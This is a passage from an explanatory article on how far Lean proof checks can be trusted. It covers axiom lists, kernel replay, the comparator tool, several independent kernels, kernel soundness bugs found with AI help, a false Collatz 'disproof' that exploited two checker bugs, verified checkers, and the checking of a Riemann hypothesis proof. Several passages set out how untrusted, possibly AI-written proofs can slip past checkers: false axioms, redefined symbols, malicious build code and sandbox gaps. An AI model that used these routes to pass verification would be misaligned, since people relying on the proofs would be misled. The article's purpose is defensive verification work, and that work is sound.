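The kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the calculation, so the trusted computing base now includes the compiler and every library function that Lean replaces with faster, separately written code when it compiles a program. Voss wrote in 2025 that Lean had hundreds of these substitutions and that they were very unlikely to all be correct.

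Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, describes a function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. The security company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The function extracts part of a string. When the requested part started at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the result was empty, and `native_decide` could prove that it was not. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the usual blue check marks appeared.

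The kernel had correctly derived the theorem from a false axiom, so this was not a kernel bug. The problem was visible in the axiom list, where a fourth name, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, followed the three standard ones.

About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the part of the fault that made memory access unsafe, and the project adopted it about three hours after the report. Another contributor removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists both fixes.

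The fourth name in the list identifies a particular calculation. Before version 4.29.0, released in March 2026, all such calculations shared one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Each calculation now has its own axiom, which a reader can inspect.

According to the manual, compiled calculations are generally trustworthy inside established tactics, where the code is fixed and people have vetted it. An untrusted source, however, chooses what its proof calculates and can search for a case that the compiled code gets wrong. External checkers cannot repeat the calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler. A model's proof that other people are meant to rely on should therefore avoid `native_decide`.

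### Replaying the proof through the kernel

The program `lean4checker`, which newer versions of Lean include as `leanchecker`, uses the kernel to recheck the proof terms that Lean saved in compiled files during the build. With the option `--fresh`, it also rechecks the imported libraries.

A replay catches theorems that got into the compiled files without passing the kernel's check. For example, Lean has a debugging option that turns off this check, and a program inside a Lean file can add an unchecked theorem directly. A replay can also expose bugs in how Lean tracks accepted theorems, such as ones that arise when it checks several proofs in parallel.

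In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried the checks on seven tiny files. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4, another claims that 1 is prime, and the other five claim that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven build successfully. Sonny also ran nanoda, allowing only the three standard axioms.

| What the file does | Axiom list | Replay | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| proves 2 + 2 = 4 honestly | none | accepts | accepts |
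| declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | shows the axiom | accepts | refuses |
| uses `sorry` | shows `sorryAx` | accepts | refuses |
| turns off the kernel's check | none | rejects | fails |
| uses a number system with only one number | `propext` | accepts | accepts |
| redefines the plus sign | none | accepts | accepts |
| defines "prime" so that 1 is prime | `propext` | accepts | accepts |

The replay accepted the added axiom and the placeholder because it only repeats the kernel's work, and the kernel accepts axioms. Listing the axioms is therefore still necessary. The last three files contain valid proofs of misleading statements. For instance, 2 + 2 = 5 is true in a system whose only number is 0, because both sides equal 0.

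A replay is also a weak defence against a skilled attacker. `lean4checker` assumes that the compiled files have the right structure, so a deliberately malformed file might make it give a wrong result. And the build runs the project's code before the replay starts.

### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Rute used a two-line trick to argue for a better tool. The first line of the file makes the plus sign mean multiplication, and the second proves `1 + 0 = 0`, since 1 × 0 is 0. The file builds, lists no suspicious axioms, and passes a replay. Lean also displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. In a project with thousands of lines, a reader could easily overlook the line that changes the meaning.

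Rute proposed that a trusted person should write the statement in a separate file, and that an officially supported program should compare each submission with it. Rob Lewis's homework grader and GasStationManager's SafeVerify already did something similar. The Lean FRO later developed comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which language models solve mathematics problems. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains how the program works:

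1. A trusted person writes the *challenge*, a file that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. A settings file names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms.
2. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
3. It does the same with the *solution*, the untrusted file that should contain the same statement with a real proof. While the solution builds, its code can read other files on the computer but can write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
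4. Comparator compares the two exports. The statements must match, and so must every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel.

The last three steps treat the solution as data and run none of its code. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files, which go straight into a program's memory and could corrupt it. According to *Export format*, nobody has to trust the exporter, because an external checker verifies what is actually in the file and can print the theorem for a person to read.

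Rute's trick fails at step 4, because the challenge uses ordinary addition. A missing theorem, as in the DeepSeek case, also fails at step 4. Sonny's added axiom and `sorry` fail at step 5, and the file that turned off the kernel's check fails at step 6. But if the challenge defines "prime" wrongly, a solution with the same definition will pass.

A mismatch can arise in good faith, because two versions of a statement can mean the same thing but differ in form, for example when Lean fills in a detail differently. Rute thought it was acceptable for such a tool to reject a few good proofs as long as it never accepted a bad one. That seems right, since an honest author can usually fix the mismatch and resubmit.

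Comparator's guarantee also depends on not compiling the solution on the same computer beforehand, because the solution's code could secretly alter the challenge. The sandbox is another weak point, and the recommended command adds a restriction to guard against a known vulnerability in it. A cautious reader can build the solution on a separate machine and use a trusted one only for checking.

When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, a person or another program has to check the answer. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to define the answer, which should be "true" or "false", and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. But Comparator would also accept a solution that defines the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and proves in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself.

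### Rechecking with other kernels

In its basic setup, comparator relies only on Lean's official kernel, which does not answer Buzzard's fourth question. Lean's release notes describe kernel bugs that also affected comparator unless the user had added an external checker. Comparator has a setting that adds nanoda, so that a false proof must get past both the kernel and nanoda. After the false Collatz proof passed an outdated version of nanoda, de Moura warned that both programs need to be current.

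Since October 2026, `lake check` has made rechecking easier. By default, it uses only the official kernel. According to de Moura, the `--paranoid` option adds four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche. It also runs a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of continuing and perhaps giving a wrong verdict.

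When `lake check` passes, all these programs have accepted the exported proofs. A pass does not show that the theorems are the intended ones, so `lake check` complements comparator but cannot replace it. Lean 4.36.0 includes comparator as a separate command, `lake comparator`.

The list of axioms that `lake check` prints is easy to misread because it covers everything in the export, including Lean's basic library. Artificial Wasteland ran the command on a project whose only theorem uses no axioms, and the command still printed all three standard ones. An unexpected axiom in the list is a warning sign, but only `#print axioms` shows which axioms a particular theorem uses.

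If one kernel rejects a proof that the others accept, at least one of them probably has a bug, and de Moura asks users to report such cases. But a checker may also stop at a time limit or decline a proof that uses a feature it does not support. Sutherland recorded both outcomes, and neither counts as a rejection.

All six kernels accepted Artificial Wasteland's 26 files. The faults fell under Buzzard's other questions: the two files that did not compile, the eight theorems with an unexpected axiom, and the thirteen passages where the site claimed more than its Lean files proved. One small website can't show how common such faults are elsewhere, but more kernels would not have exposed the thirteen overstatements, because someone had to compare the site's text with the Lean code to find them.

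### How much checking is enough

The strictest checks are too slow for training, where a system may have to judge millions of proofs. In Rute's thread, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argued that a full replay suits high-profile results but not a training loop. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a faster check that trusts Lean to behave correctly while processing the submitted code. The documentation says a creative attacker could get an invalid proof past this check, and it recommends isolated checkers for untrusted code. The periodic strict checks that Rute proposed can offset much of this weakness in training.

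Benchmarks have far fewer proofs to judge, so every solution that counts can go through comparator. The benchmark lean-eval does this, and according to its page on Reservoir, solvers write their proofs in their own files and don't change the statement or settings. When money or a famous problem is at stake, running more kernels is a small burden compared with the harm of announcing a false result.

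| Situation | Checks | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday work on one's own proofs | check marks, plus the axiom list before relying on a result | Lean and the authors of imported libraries |
| Training | a fast comparison with a fixed statement and permitted axioms for every proof, and comparator on a random sample | the fast check, for proofs outside the sample |
| Benchmarks | comparator with nanoda for every solution that counts, and a review of any answers the solver filled in | the sandbox and the benchmark's formal statements |
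| Prize claims | comparator and all available kernels in current versions, on a machine that has never run the submitted code, and several experts to read the statement | Lean's logic, the experts' reading, and the absence of a flaw that all the kernels share |

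## What to do about bugs in the checker itself

Running several kernels helps only if a false proof that one kernel accepts will probably be rejected by another. That depends on the kinds of bugs kernels have and on how much the kernels have in common.

People who look for *soundness bugs*, flaws that let a checker accept a false statement, usually try to prove `False`. Lean and Rocq define `False` to have no proof, and every other statement follows from it.

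### Searching for kernel bugs with AI

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, which introduced several soundness bugs.

In March 2026 a researcher named Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search several checkers for soundness bugs for about 72 hours, with tips from experts on where to look. Claude found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, Carneiro's checker. Any such proof establishes that the checker has a bug. Claude found none in Lean's official kernel, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that a checker has no bugs. The counts can't be used to rank the checkers, because the tips for Rocq were more precise than the others.

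The official kernel's clean result did not last long. On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture appeared three days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. De Moura lists six changes that fixed them. On 24 August he published a second postmortem, on what he called the kernel soundness bug hunt. Breitner recalls a "short spike" of such discoveries in Lean's kernel, in its other checkers and in other proof assistants.

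### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

The bug became public within a few days:

- **About 21 July 2026:** nanoda received a fix for a soundness bug that Jeremy Chen had reported.
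- **25 July:** Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda.
- **28 July:** Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and new releases followed.

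The bug was in the kernel's handling of *nested inductive types*, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a programmer might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. Some parts of the original could disappear in the translation, and the kernel never checked whether those parts were well-formed. De Moura calls this a mistake in the code and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

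Nanoda did check those parts, but it was missing a check on a different kind of expression, which extracts a component from a larger object. The false proof used both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in a part that Lean ignored.

One proof exploited two unrelated bugs, which may seem suspicious. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models capable of finding the kernel bug had only just become available. If the model did use the report, then publishing a bug report also helps a suggester find a way past the checker, at least until everyone has updated.

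An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the false proof on the day Kumar published it. The Lean FRO has since made nanoda a default check on its public website for comparator, the program that compares a proof with a trusted statement. The FRO also tracks changes to nanoda daily.

### Why the kernel has to catch the error itself

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the Collatz bug, because Lean's front end checks the parts that the kernel did not check. Exploiting the bug required *metaprogramming*, which here means code that builds a definition and passes it directly to the kernel. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming.

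De Moura rejected this because an attacker can bypass the front end, and external checkers strengthen his case. They read a file of exported data, which anyone can write without running Lean. If the kernel's soundness depended on the front end, the front end, which is far larger than the kernel, would also become part of the trusted computing base.

Moving complicated features out of the kernel is a more promising idea, and Lean's history supports it. Lean 3 translated nested types into simple ones outside the kernel. Carneiro explains that Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed, so the Collatz bug was in code that the earlier design would have kept out of the kernel.

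This is close to Paulson's complaint that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone mainly concerned with soundness, and calls Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of correctness, "the ultimate". Paulson also acknowledges soundness bugs in his own system, Isabelle, so a simpler logic reduces the risk without removing it.

Lean could in principle follow his advice. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results obey the expected rules. The drawback is that these rules become proved equations, which have to appear explicitly in the proof, whereas Lean's kernel currently applies the rules automatically when it calculates.

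### What a second checker adds

Suppose that two checkers each accept one in 1,000 false proofs. If their failures are independent, both will accept only one in a million. In general, the probability is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

If the second checker accepts a tenth of the false proofs that get past the first, both accept one false proof in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their errors were independent. If the second checker contains a copy of the faulty code, it accepts every false proof that the first one does.

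Carneiro wrote lean4lean to do the same things as the official kernel in the same order, and most of the bugs and oddities he found in one were also in the other. Lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code, so it had the Collatz bug too. Carneiro had a good reason for this design, because a proof that lean4lean is correct would also be strong evidence that the official kernel is correct. But the similarity makes lean4lean a poor independent check on the official kernel.

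Separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities, working independently, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if failures were independent, because programmers working alone had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

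Lean's checkers also implement the same specification. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, a correct checker in any programming language would accept a proof of `False`. Comparing the checkers' verdicts would never expose the inconsistency, because they would all agree.

A second checker is useful even if it is not fully independent of the first. Nanoda caught every bug from Selsam's search, so it evidently shares only some of the official kernel's failures. A second checker also makes deliberate attacks harder, because an attacker needs a single proof that gets past both programs, and the attack stops working as soon as the developers of either one fix their bug. Each additional kernel is another program the proof must get past, provided that the user keeps that kernel up to date.

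### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of proof checkers for Lean. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including some written in Haskell, COBOL, TeX and x86-64 assembly language. Some are variants of the same program. Each checker runs on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

The Arena ranks checkers by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by their speed on Mathlib. Declining a test, crashing, or running out of time does not count as a mistake.

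| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Tests declined | Computing time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.6 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |

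The table leaves out declined corner cases. The times are instruction counts converted at a fixed rate of six billion per second, so they do not depend on the computer or the number of processors used.

In all seven of its mistakes, lean4lean fails to accept a valid test, which is safer than accepting an invalid one. One of these is a large test named `navier-stokes-euler`, which the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche all accept.

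Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proof. The other nine each accepted between one and six. One test, which concerns the calculation rules for nested inductive types, fooled six of those nine. These six accepted 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 invalid proofs respectively. If each checker's mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance that all six would share at least one would be about

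97 × (2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6) / 97⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in six million. Judging by their names, some of the six share code, and some tests are simply harder than others. Both are reasons not to multiply failure rates. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the mistakes cluster.

The Arena's developers add tests as people find new bugs. The Collatz exploit is now one of the tests, so a checker that repeats that mistake will fail publicly. But a checker can get a perfect score and still have bugs that nobody has thought to test for. Carneiro says of testing in general that soundness bugs tend to be in cases the developer never considered, which are also the cases that lack tests.

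### Proving a checker correct

A proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody has thought of. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly for this reason, since Lean can express both a program and theorems about it. His correctness proof has four parts:

1. He defined Lean's typing rules in Lean, using a simplified kind of term. The definition specifies when a term has a given type and when two terms count as equal.
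2. He defined how the kernel's real terms, which carry extra information for speed and convenience, correspond to the simplified ones.
3. He wrote a specification for each central function of the checker. If the function that infers types returns a type for a term, the rules must give the term that type. If the function that simplifies terms turns one into another, the rules must make the two equal. If the comparison function returns "true", the rules must make its two inputs equal.
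4. He proved that the functions meet their specifications.

The specification for comparison requires nothing when the function returns "false". A wrong "false" can make the checker reject a valid proof, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one.

The functions call each other, and in Lean's logic some calculations never end. Carneiro therefore limits the depth of certain calls to 1,000, which is enough for all of Mathlib, and the checker reports an error if it reaches the limit. The limit also lets him prove the theorem by induction on that depth.

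Carneiro's published proof covers the main body of the checker for a fixed set of definitions. It doesn't yet cover inductive types or the code that adds new definitions, and a kernel that can't add definitions is of no practical use. The Collatz bug was in the unproved part, and de Moura says that finishing the proof would have exposed it.

The proof also depends on some unproved conjectures about Lean's logic. One is that if a term has two types, the rules make those types equal. Carneiro thought he had proved this in his 2019 master's thesis, but he later found an error in a technical lemma. He still believes the conjecture, and Lean's consistency does not depend on it. But the error went unnoticed in a written proof by a leading expert on Lean's logic, which is a good argument for having a computer check such proofs.

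The work has already uncovered a soundness bug. Lean stores a small number with each term to record whether it contains certain variables, so the kernel can skip unnecessary work. This number could overflow in an extremely deep term. Lean then printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means "no such variables". The kernel would take a shortcut that was valid only without such variables, and could then accept a contradiction.

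Carneiro found this bug by trying to prove that the stored number was always right, without running the checker on any bad proof. When he could not prove it, he worked backwards from the failure to an exploit. Running lean4lean as a second checker might not have helped, because it uses the same data structure for terms as the official kernel. After he reported the bug, Lean's developers made the program stop when the overflow occurs, which blocks the exploit. Carneiro's proof still has to assume something about the stored number that is strictly false, but the case that contradicts it can no longer arise in practice.

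In October, de Moura expected the rest of lean4lean's verification to be done within a few months. Breitner mentioned rumours in early December that AI had finished the theory, though nobody had published it yet.

Rocq has a comparable project, MetaRocq. It is further along on the theory, according to Carneiro, but its checker cannot yet handle Rocq's whole standard library. It also assumes, without proof, that the component that checks whether recursive functions are acceptable is correct, though that component has caused soundness bugs in the past.

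### Con-leche

With new kernel bugs appearing every few weeks, Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean. On 30 July, two days after Gopinathan's report, he asked Claude to modify a copy of nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a small, separate system for set theory. Each time the checker accepted a proof, it would also have built a set-theoretic argument for that proof, though this would not have shown that the checker was right in general.

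After a few weeks Breitner's program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow, and he abandoned the approach. Building the extra arguments took a lot of bookkeeping, and some steps needed extra checks. For example, a checker often has to apply a function by substituting the argument for the function's variable. An ordinary kernel does this at once because it has already checked the types, but Breitner's program first had to confirm again that the argument belonged to the function's domain.

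Con-leche can run without justifying each step because its proof covers the checking algorithm once and for all. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models wrote the checker and its proof in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. The main theorem is that every *environment* con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems accepted so far.

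The model follows one that Carneiro had worked out for Lean's logic. It gives each type and each term a meaning as a set, in such a way that:

- a term of a given type is a member of the set for that type;
- two terms that the rules treat as equal stand for the same set;
- a true statement is a set with one member, and a false statement is the empty set.

A proof is a term whose type is the statement it proves, so in the model it is a member of the set that represents that statement. `False` is represented by the empty set. If con-leche's algorithm accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible, so the algorithm never accepts one.

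The same argument applies to any statement that is false in the model, and to axioms. If somebody declares a false axiom, the resulting environment has no model, so con-leche cannot accept it.

The theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the model, `p ∧ q` and `q ∧ p` stand for the same set, because one is true exactly when the other is. A checker may still treat them as different statements, as Lean's kernel does. Being stricter than the model makes a checker less convenient, but it can't cause the checker to accept a false theorem.

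The theorem covers both mistakes in the code and flaws in Lean's logic. A missing check like the one behind the Collatz bug would have made a step of the consistency proof impossible to complete. The theorem also answers the suspicion that Lean's treatment of nested types was unsound in theory. Breitner had always found the theory plausible and thought the danger was in the "hairy bookkeeping" of the code.

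Con-leche's performance lead over the official kernel has grown since October, even though programs proved correct have a reputation for being slow. In the Lean Kernel Arena's late November measurements, con-leche executed about half as many instructions on Mathlib as the official kernel and used 4.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 9.9 for the official kernel.

### The same algorithm in Rust

Con-leche's proof covers an algorithm written in Lean but not Lean's compiler or runtime. A bug in either could make the running program accept something that the algorithm would reject.

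Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron *refines* con-leche's algorithm. This means that if con-ron accepts a proof, the algorithm would accept it too, so con-leche's consistency theorem applies to both.

Con-ron follows the same reasoning as con-leche, so it can't serve as a check on that reasoning, but the theorem already covers it. The theorem doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime, and con-ron uses Rust's instead of Lean's. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both. This is a more deliberate use of a second program than hoping that two teams will make different mistakes. Con-ron is also faster, executing a little over half as many instructions as con-leche on Mathlib.

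A verified checker makes it easier to change the logic safely. Arthur Adjedj is working on a plan to simplify the rules that Lean's kernels must implement. Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof each time. If a change introduced a contradiction, he could not correctly repair the proof.

### Is the argument circular?

An AI system wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and the proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Each of these facts could lead a reader to object that the argument relies on the very thing in doubt.

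Claude's authorship of the proof is the least important concern, because trust in an accepted proof does not depend on who wrote it. But somebody has to read the formal statement, because if it defines "consistent" or "accepts" wrongly, con-leche could have a valid proof of a theorem that guarantees nothing. Breitner supervised the work closely, and there is a written explanation of the proof idea that others can compare with the code.

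The official kernel's role is more troubling, because con-leche exists to protect people from that kernel's bugs. If con-leche has a flaw that makes its consistency theorem false, then the official kernel accepted an invalid proof of that theorem. The kernel must therefore have a soundness bug too, and the consistency proof must exploit it. That combination is very unlikely to happen by accident, but less unlikely if a model searched for anything the kernel would accept. Claude wrote the proof, so this possibility is worth checking.

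Other kernels can provide an independent check of con-leche's consistency proof. The Lean Kernel Arena has a large test named `con-leche`, which 27 of the 36 checkers accept, including nanoda and lean4lean. Seven did not finish or declined it, and the two that rejected it also reject many other valid proofs. If the test contains the consistency proof, as its name suggests, an invalid version could have passed only if more than two dozen programs had a bug that let it through. Con-leche is one of the 27, but its own acceptance is not evidence here, because a flawed checker might well accept a flawed proof about itself.

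The assumption about set theory is unavoidable because, by Gödel's theorem, a proof of this kind has to assume something that Lean's own logic cannot prove. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* gives the exact strength of the assumption, drawing on earlier work by Werner and Carneiro. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building sets. Any consistency proof for the whole of Lean's logic must assume at least this much.

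This makes the assumption less of a weakness than it first appears. If that set theory were inconsistent, Lean's logic would be too, and every theorem in Mathlib would be in doubt, whichever kernel had checked it. Anyone who relies on Lean proofs has therefore already accepted the assumption, with or without con-leche.

Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean's logic proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as the Collatz conjecture, if and only if the extended set theory does. A mathematician who trusts that set theory therefore has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements. Consistency alone would be a fairly weak guarantee, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, if set theory is consistent, it stays consistent after one adds the false axiom "set theory is inconsistent".

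### Compilers, runtimes and hardware

The proofs about con-leche and con-ron cover only the source code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes what can go wrong below that level. kirancodes tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. They removed the proofs and documentation and had Claude attack the program without telling it that the code was verified.

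Claude spent a night *fuzzing* lean-zip, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime. For an array of nearly the largest possible size, the runtime's size calculation overflowed and it reserved far too little space, so later data could overwrite other parts of memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Claude also found that a malicious file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

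No known false proof has used that runtime bug to get past a checker, and the bug does not affect Lean's logic. But con-leche depends on the same runtime, and corrupted memory could in principle change a verdict. The copy of the official kernel that stops on memory corruption reduces this risk for one kernel. Con-ron also reduces the risk because it does not use Lean's runtime.

Compilers are a separate risk. In the faulty string function that Trail of Bits found, the compiled code did not match the logical definition. A proof about a program uses the definition, but the computer runs the compiled code. A verified checker that depended on such a function could therefore give a wrong result even if the proof of its correctness was valid. De Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler for this reason. Until then, the best protection is to check a proof with both con-leche and con-ron, because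 a compiler bug would have to affect both programs in the same way to go unnoticed.

Con-ron has its own dependencies, Aeneas and the Rust compiler. Aeneas has to represent the meaning of Rust code correctly, or the refinement proof is about a different program from the one that runs. The compiler has to be correct too. Both checkers also need a working operating system and processor, which they share if they run on the same machine. Running them on different kinds of computer would remove most of that overlap. They would still share the exported file, so a user also has to make sure that both computers received the same one.

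## A worked case: the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and thousands of published results assume it. Nobody could referee the proof in the usual way, because Alpöge released only Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it.

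Every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. For each function in a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 also has real part ½.

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. Its zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number. According to the online map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the code that proves the two claims has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or *modules*, and almost no comments.

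### The first day's checks

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the result of each check as it came in. He finished compiling the code at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and most of the other checks finished within the next five and a quarter hours.

| Check | Sutherland's result | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the code | all 175,187 modules, no errors | broken or missing code |
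| List the axioms | only the three standard ones, for all five main theorems | a hidden `sorry`, an added axiom, a calculation by compiled code |
| Compare the library files | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others match the official copies byte for byte | an altered library |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | all accepted | theorems that got into the compiled files unchecked |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | a bug in the official kernel that nanoda does not share |
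| con-leche, on the exported proof | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | coding mistakes in the other kernels, a flaw in Lean's logic |
| con-leche's comparison with a trusted challenge | all five theorems match | a changed statement or definition |
| lean4lean, module by module | all accepted | mistakes in the official kernel's C++ code that lean4lean did not copy |

Comparing the library files reveals changed definitions, which the axiom list does not show. Suppose the release had come with its own copy of Mathlib, with `riemannZeta` defined as some simpler function. The theorem would have read exactly as it should and used only the standard axioms, but it would have been about the wrong function.

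The challenge file also had to be checked, since comparing a proof with an altered challenge proves nothing. Sutherland computed the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash matched that of a challenge that a separate project had built and published.

Two of the checkers did not accept the proof at first. Lean4lean reached its default step limit in five modules with long calculations, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that comes with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because it did not support one of the proof's inductive types, so Sutherland built a newer version that did.

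When Sutherland updated his results at 22:05 UTC, the official kernel and comparator, the program that checks a solution against a trusted statement, were still processing the exported proof. The official kernel runs on a single thread, and Maier reports that it had not finished by the morning of 22 November. By then con-ron had accepted the proof, and a second build, in a sandbox without network access, had produced an identical export. The second build was a precaution against code that tampers with the result.

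Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so a model from the company behind the proof was operating the checkers. That would be a reasonable worry if nobody else had checked. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he had separately compiled the proof, listed its axioms, replayed it through the kernel and run nanoda, all without errors. He also used Claude Code, but he published the scripts, and dozens of other people built the code and got the same export file.

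### The communities' certification

On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. **Is the statement right?** It is Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
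2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Comparator and con-leche each compared the theorem with a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Both found an exact match.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers accepted it. They worked on exported data, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

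The fourth answer seems to conflict with Maier's report that the official kernel was still working on the export a day later. The communities may have meant the replay of the compiled files, which the official kernel had finished on the first day, or someone else's run. The discrepancy matters little, because nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the whole export.

The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of 26 November, the Lean groups had not certified the theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, although the same checkers had accepted their proofs. Those theorems lacked statements that the community had vetted in advance.

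### Two kinds of statement

With its conditions in a different order, Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is:

```lean
∀ z : ℂ, z ≠ 1 → (∀ k : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) →
  riemannZeta z = 0 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

Here `ℂ` is the type of complex numbers and `z.re` is the real part of z. The second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without it the statement would be false, since the zeta function is zero at −2.

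The condition `z ≠ 1` shows how years of public scrutiny can refine a formal statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean gives it a "junk value" there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added the function and the hypothesis to Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version lacked the condition, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the junk value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the condition is harmless but unnecessary.

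All of this happened before Alpöge's release. He therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

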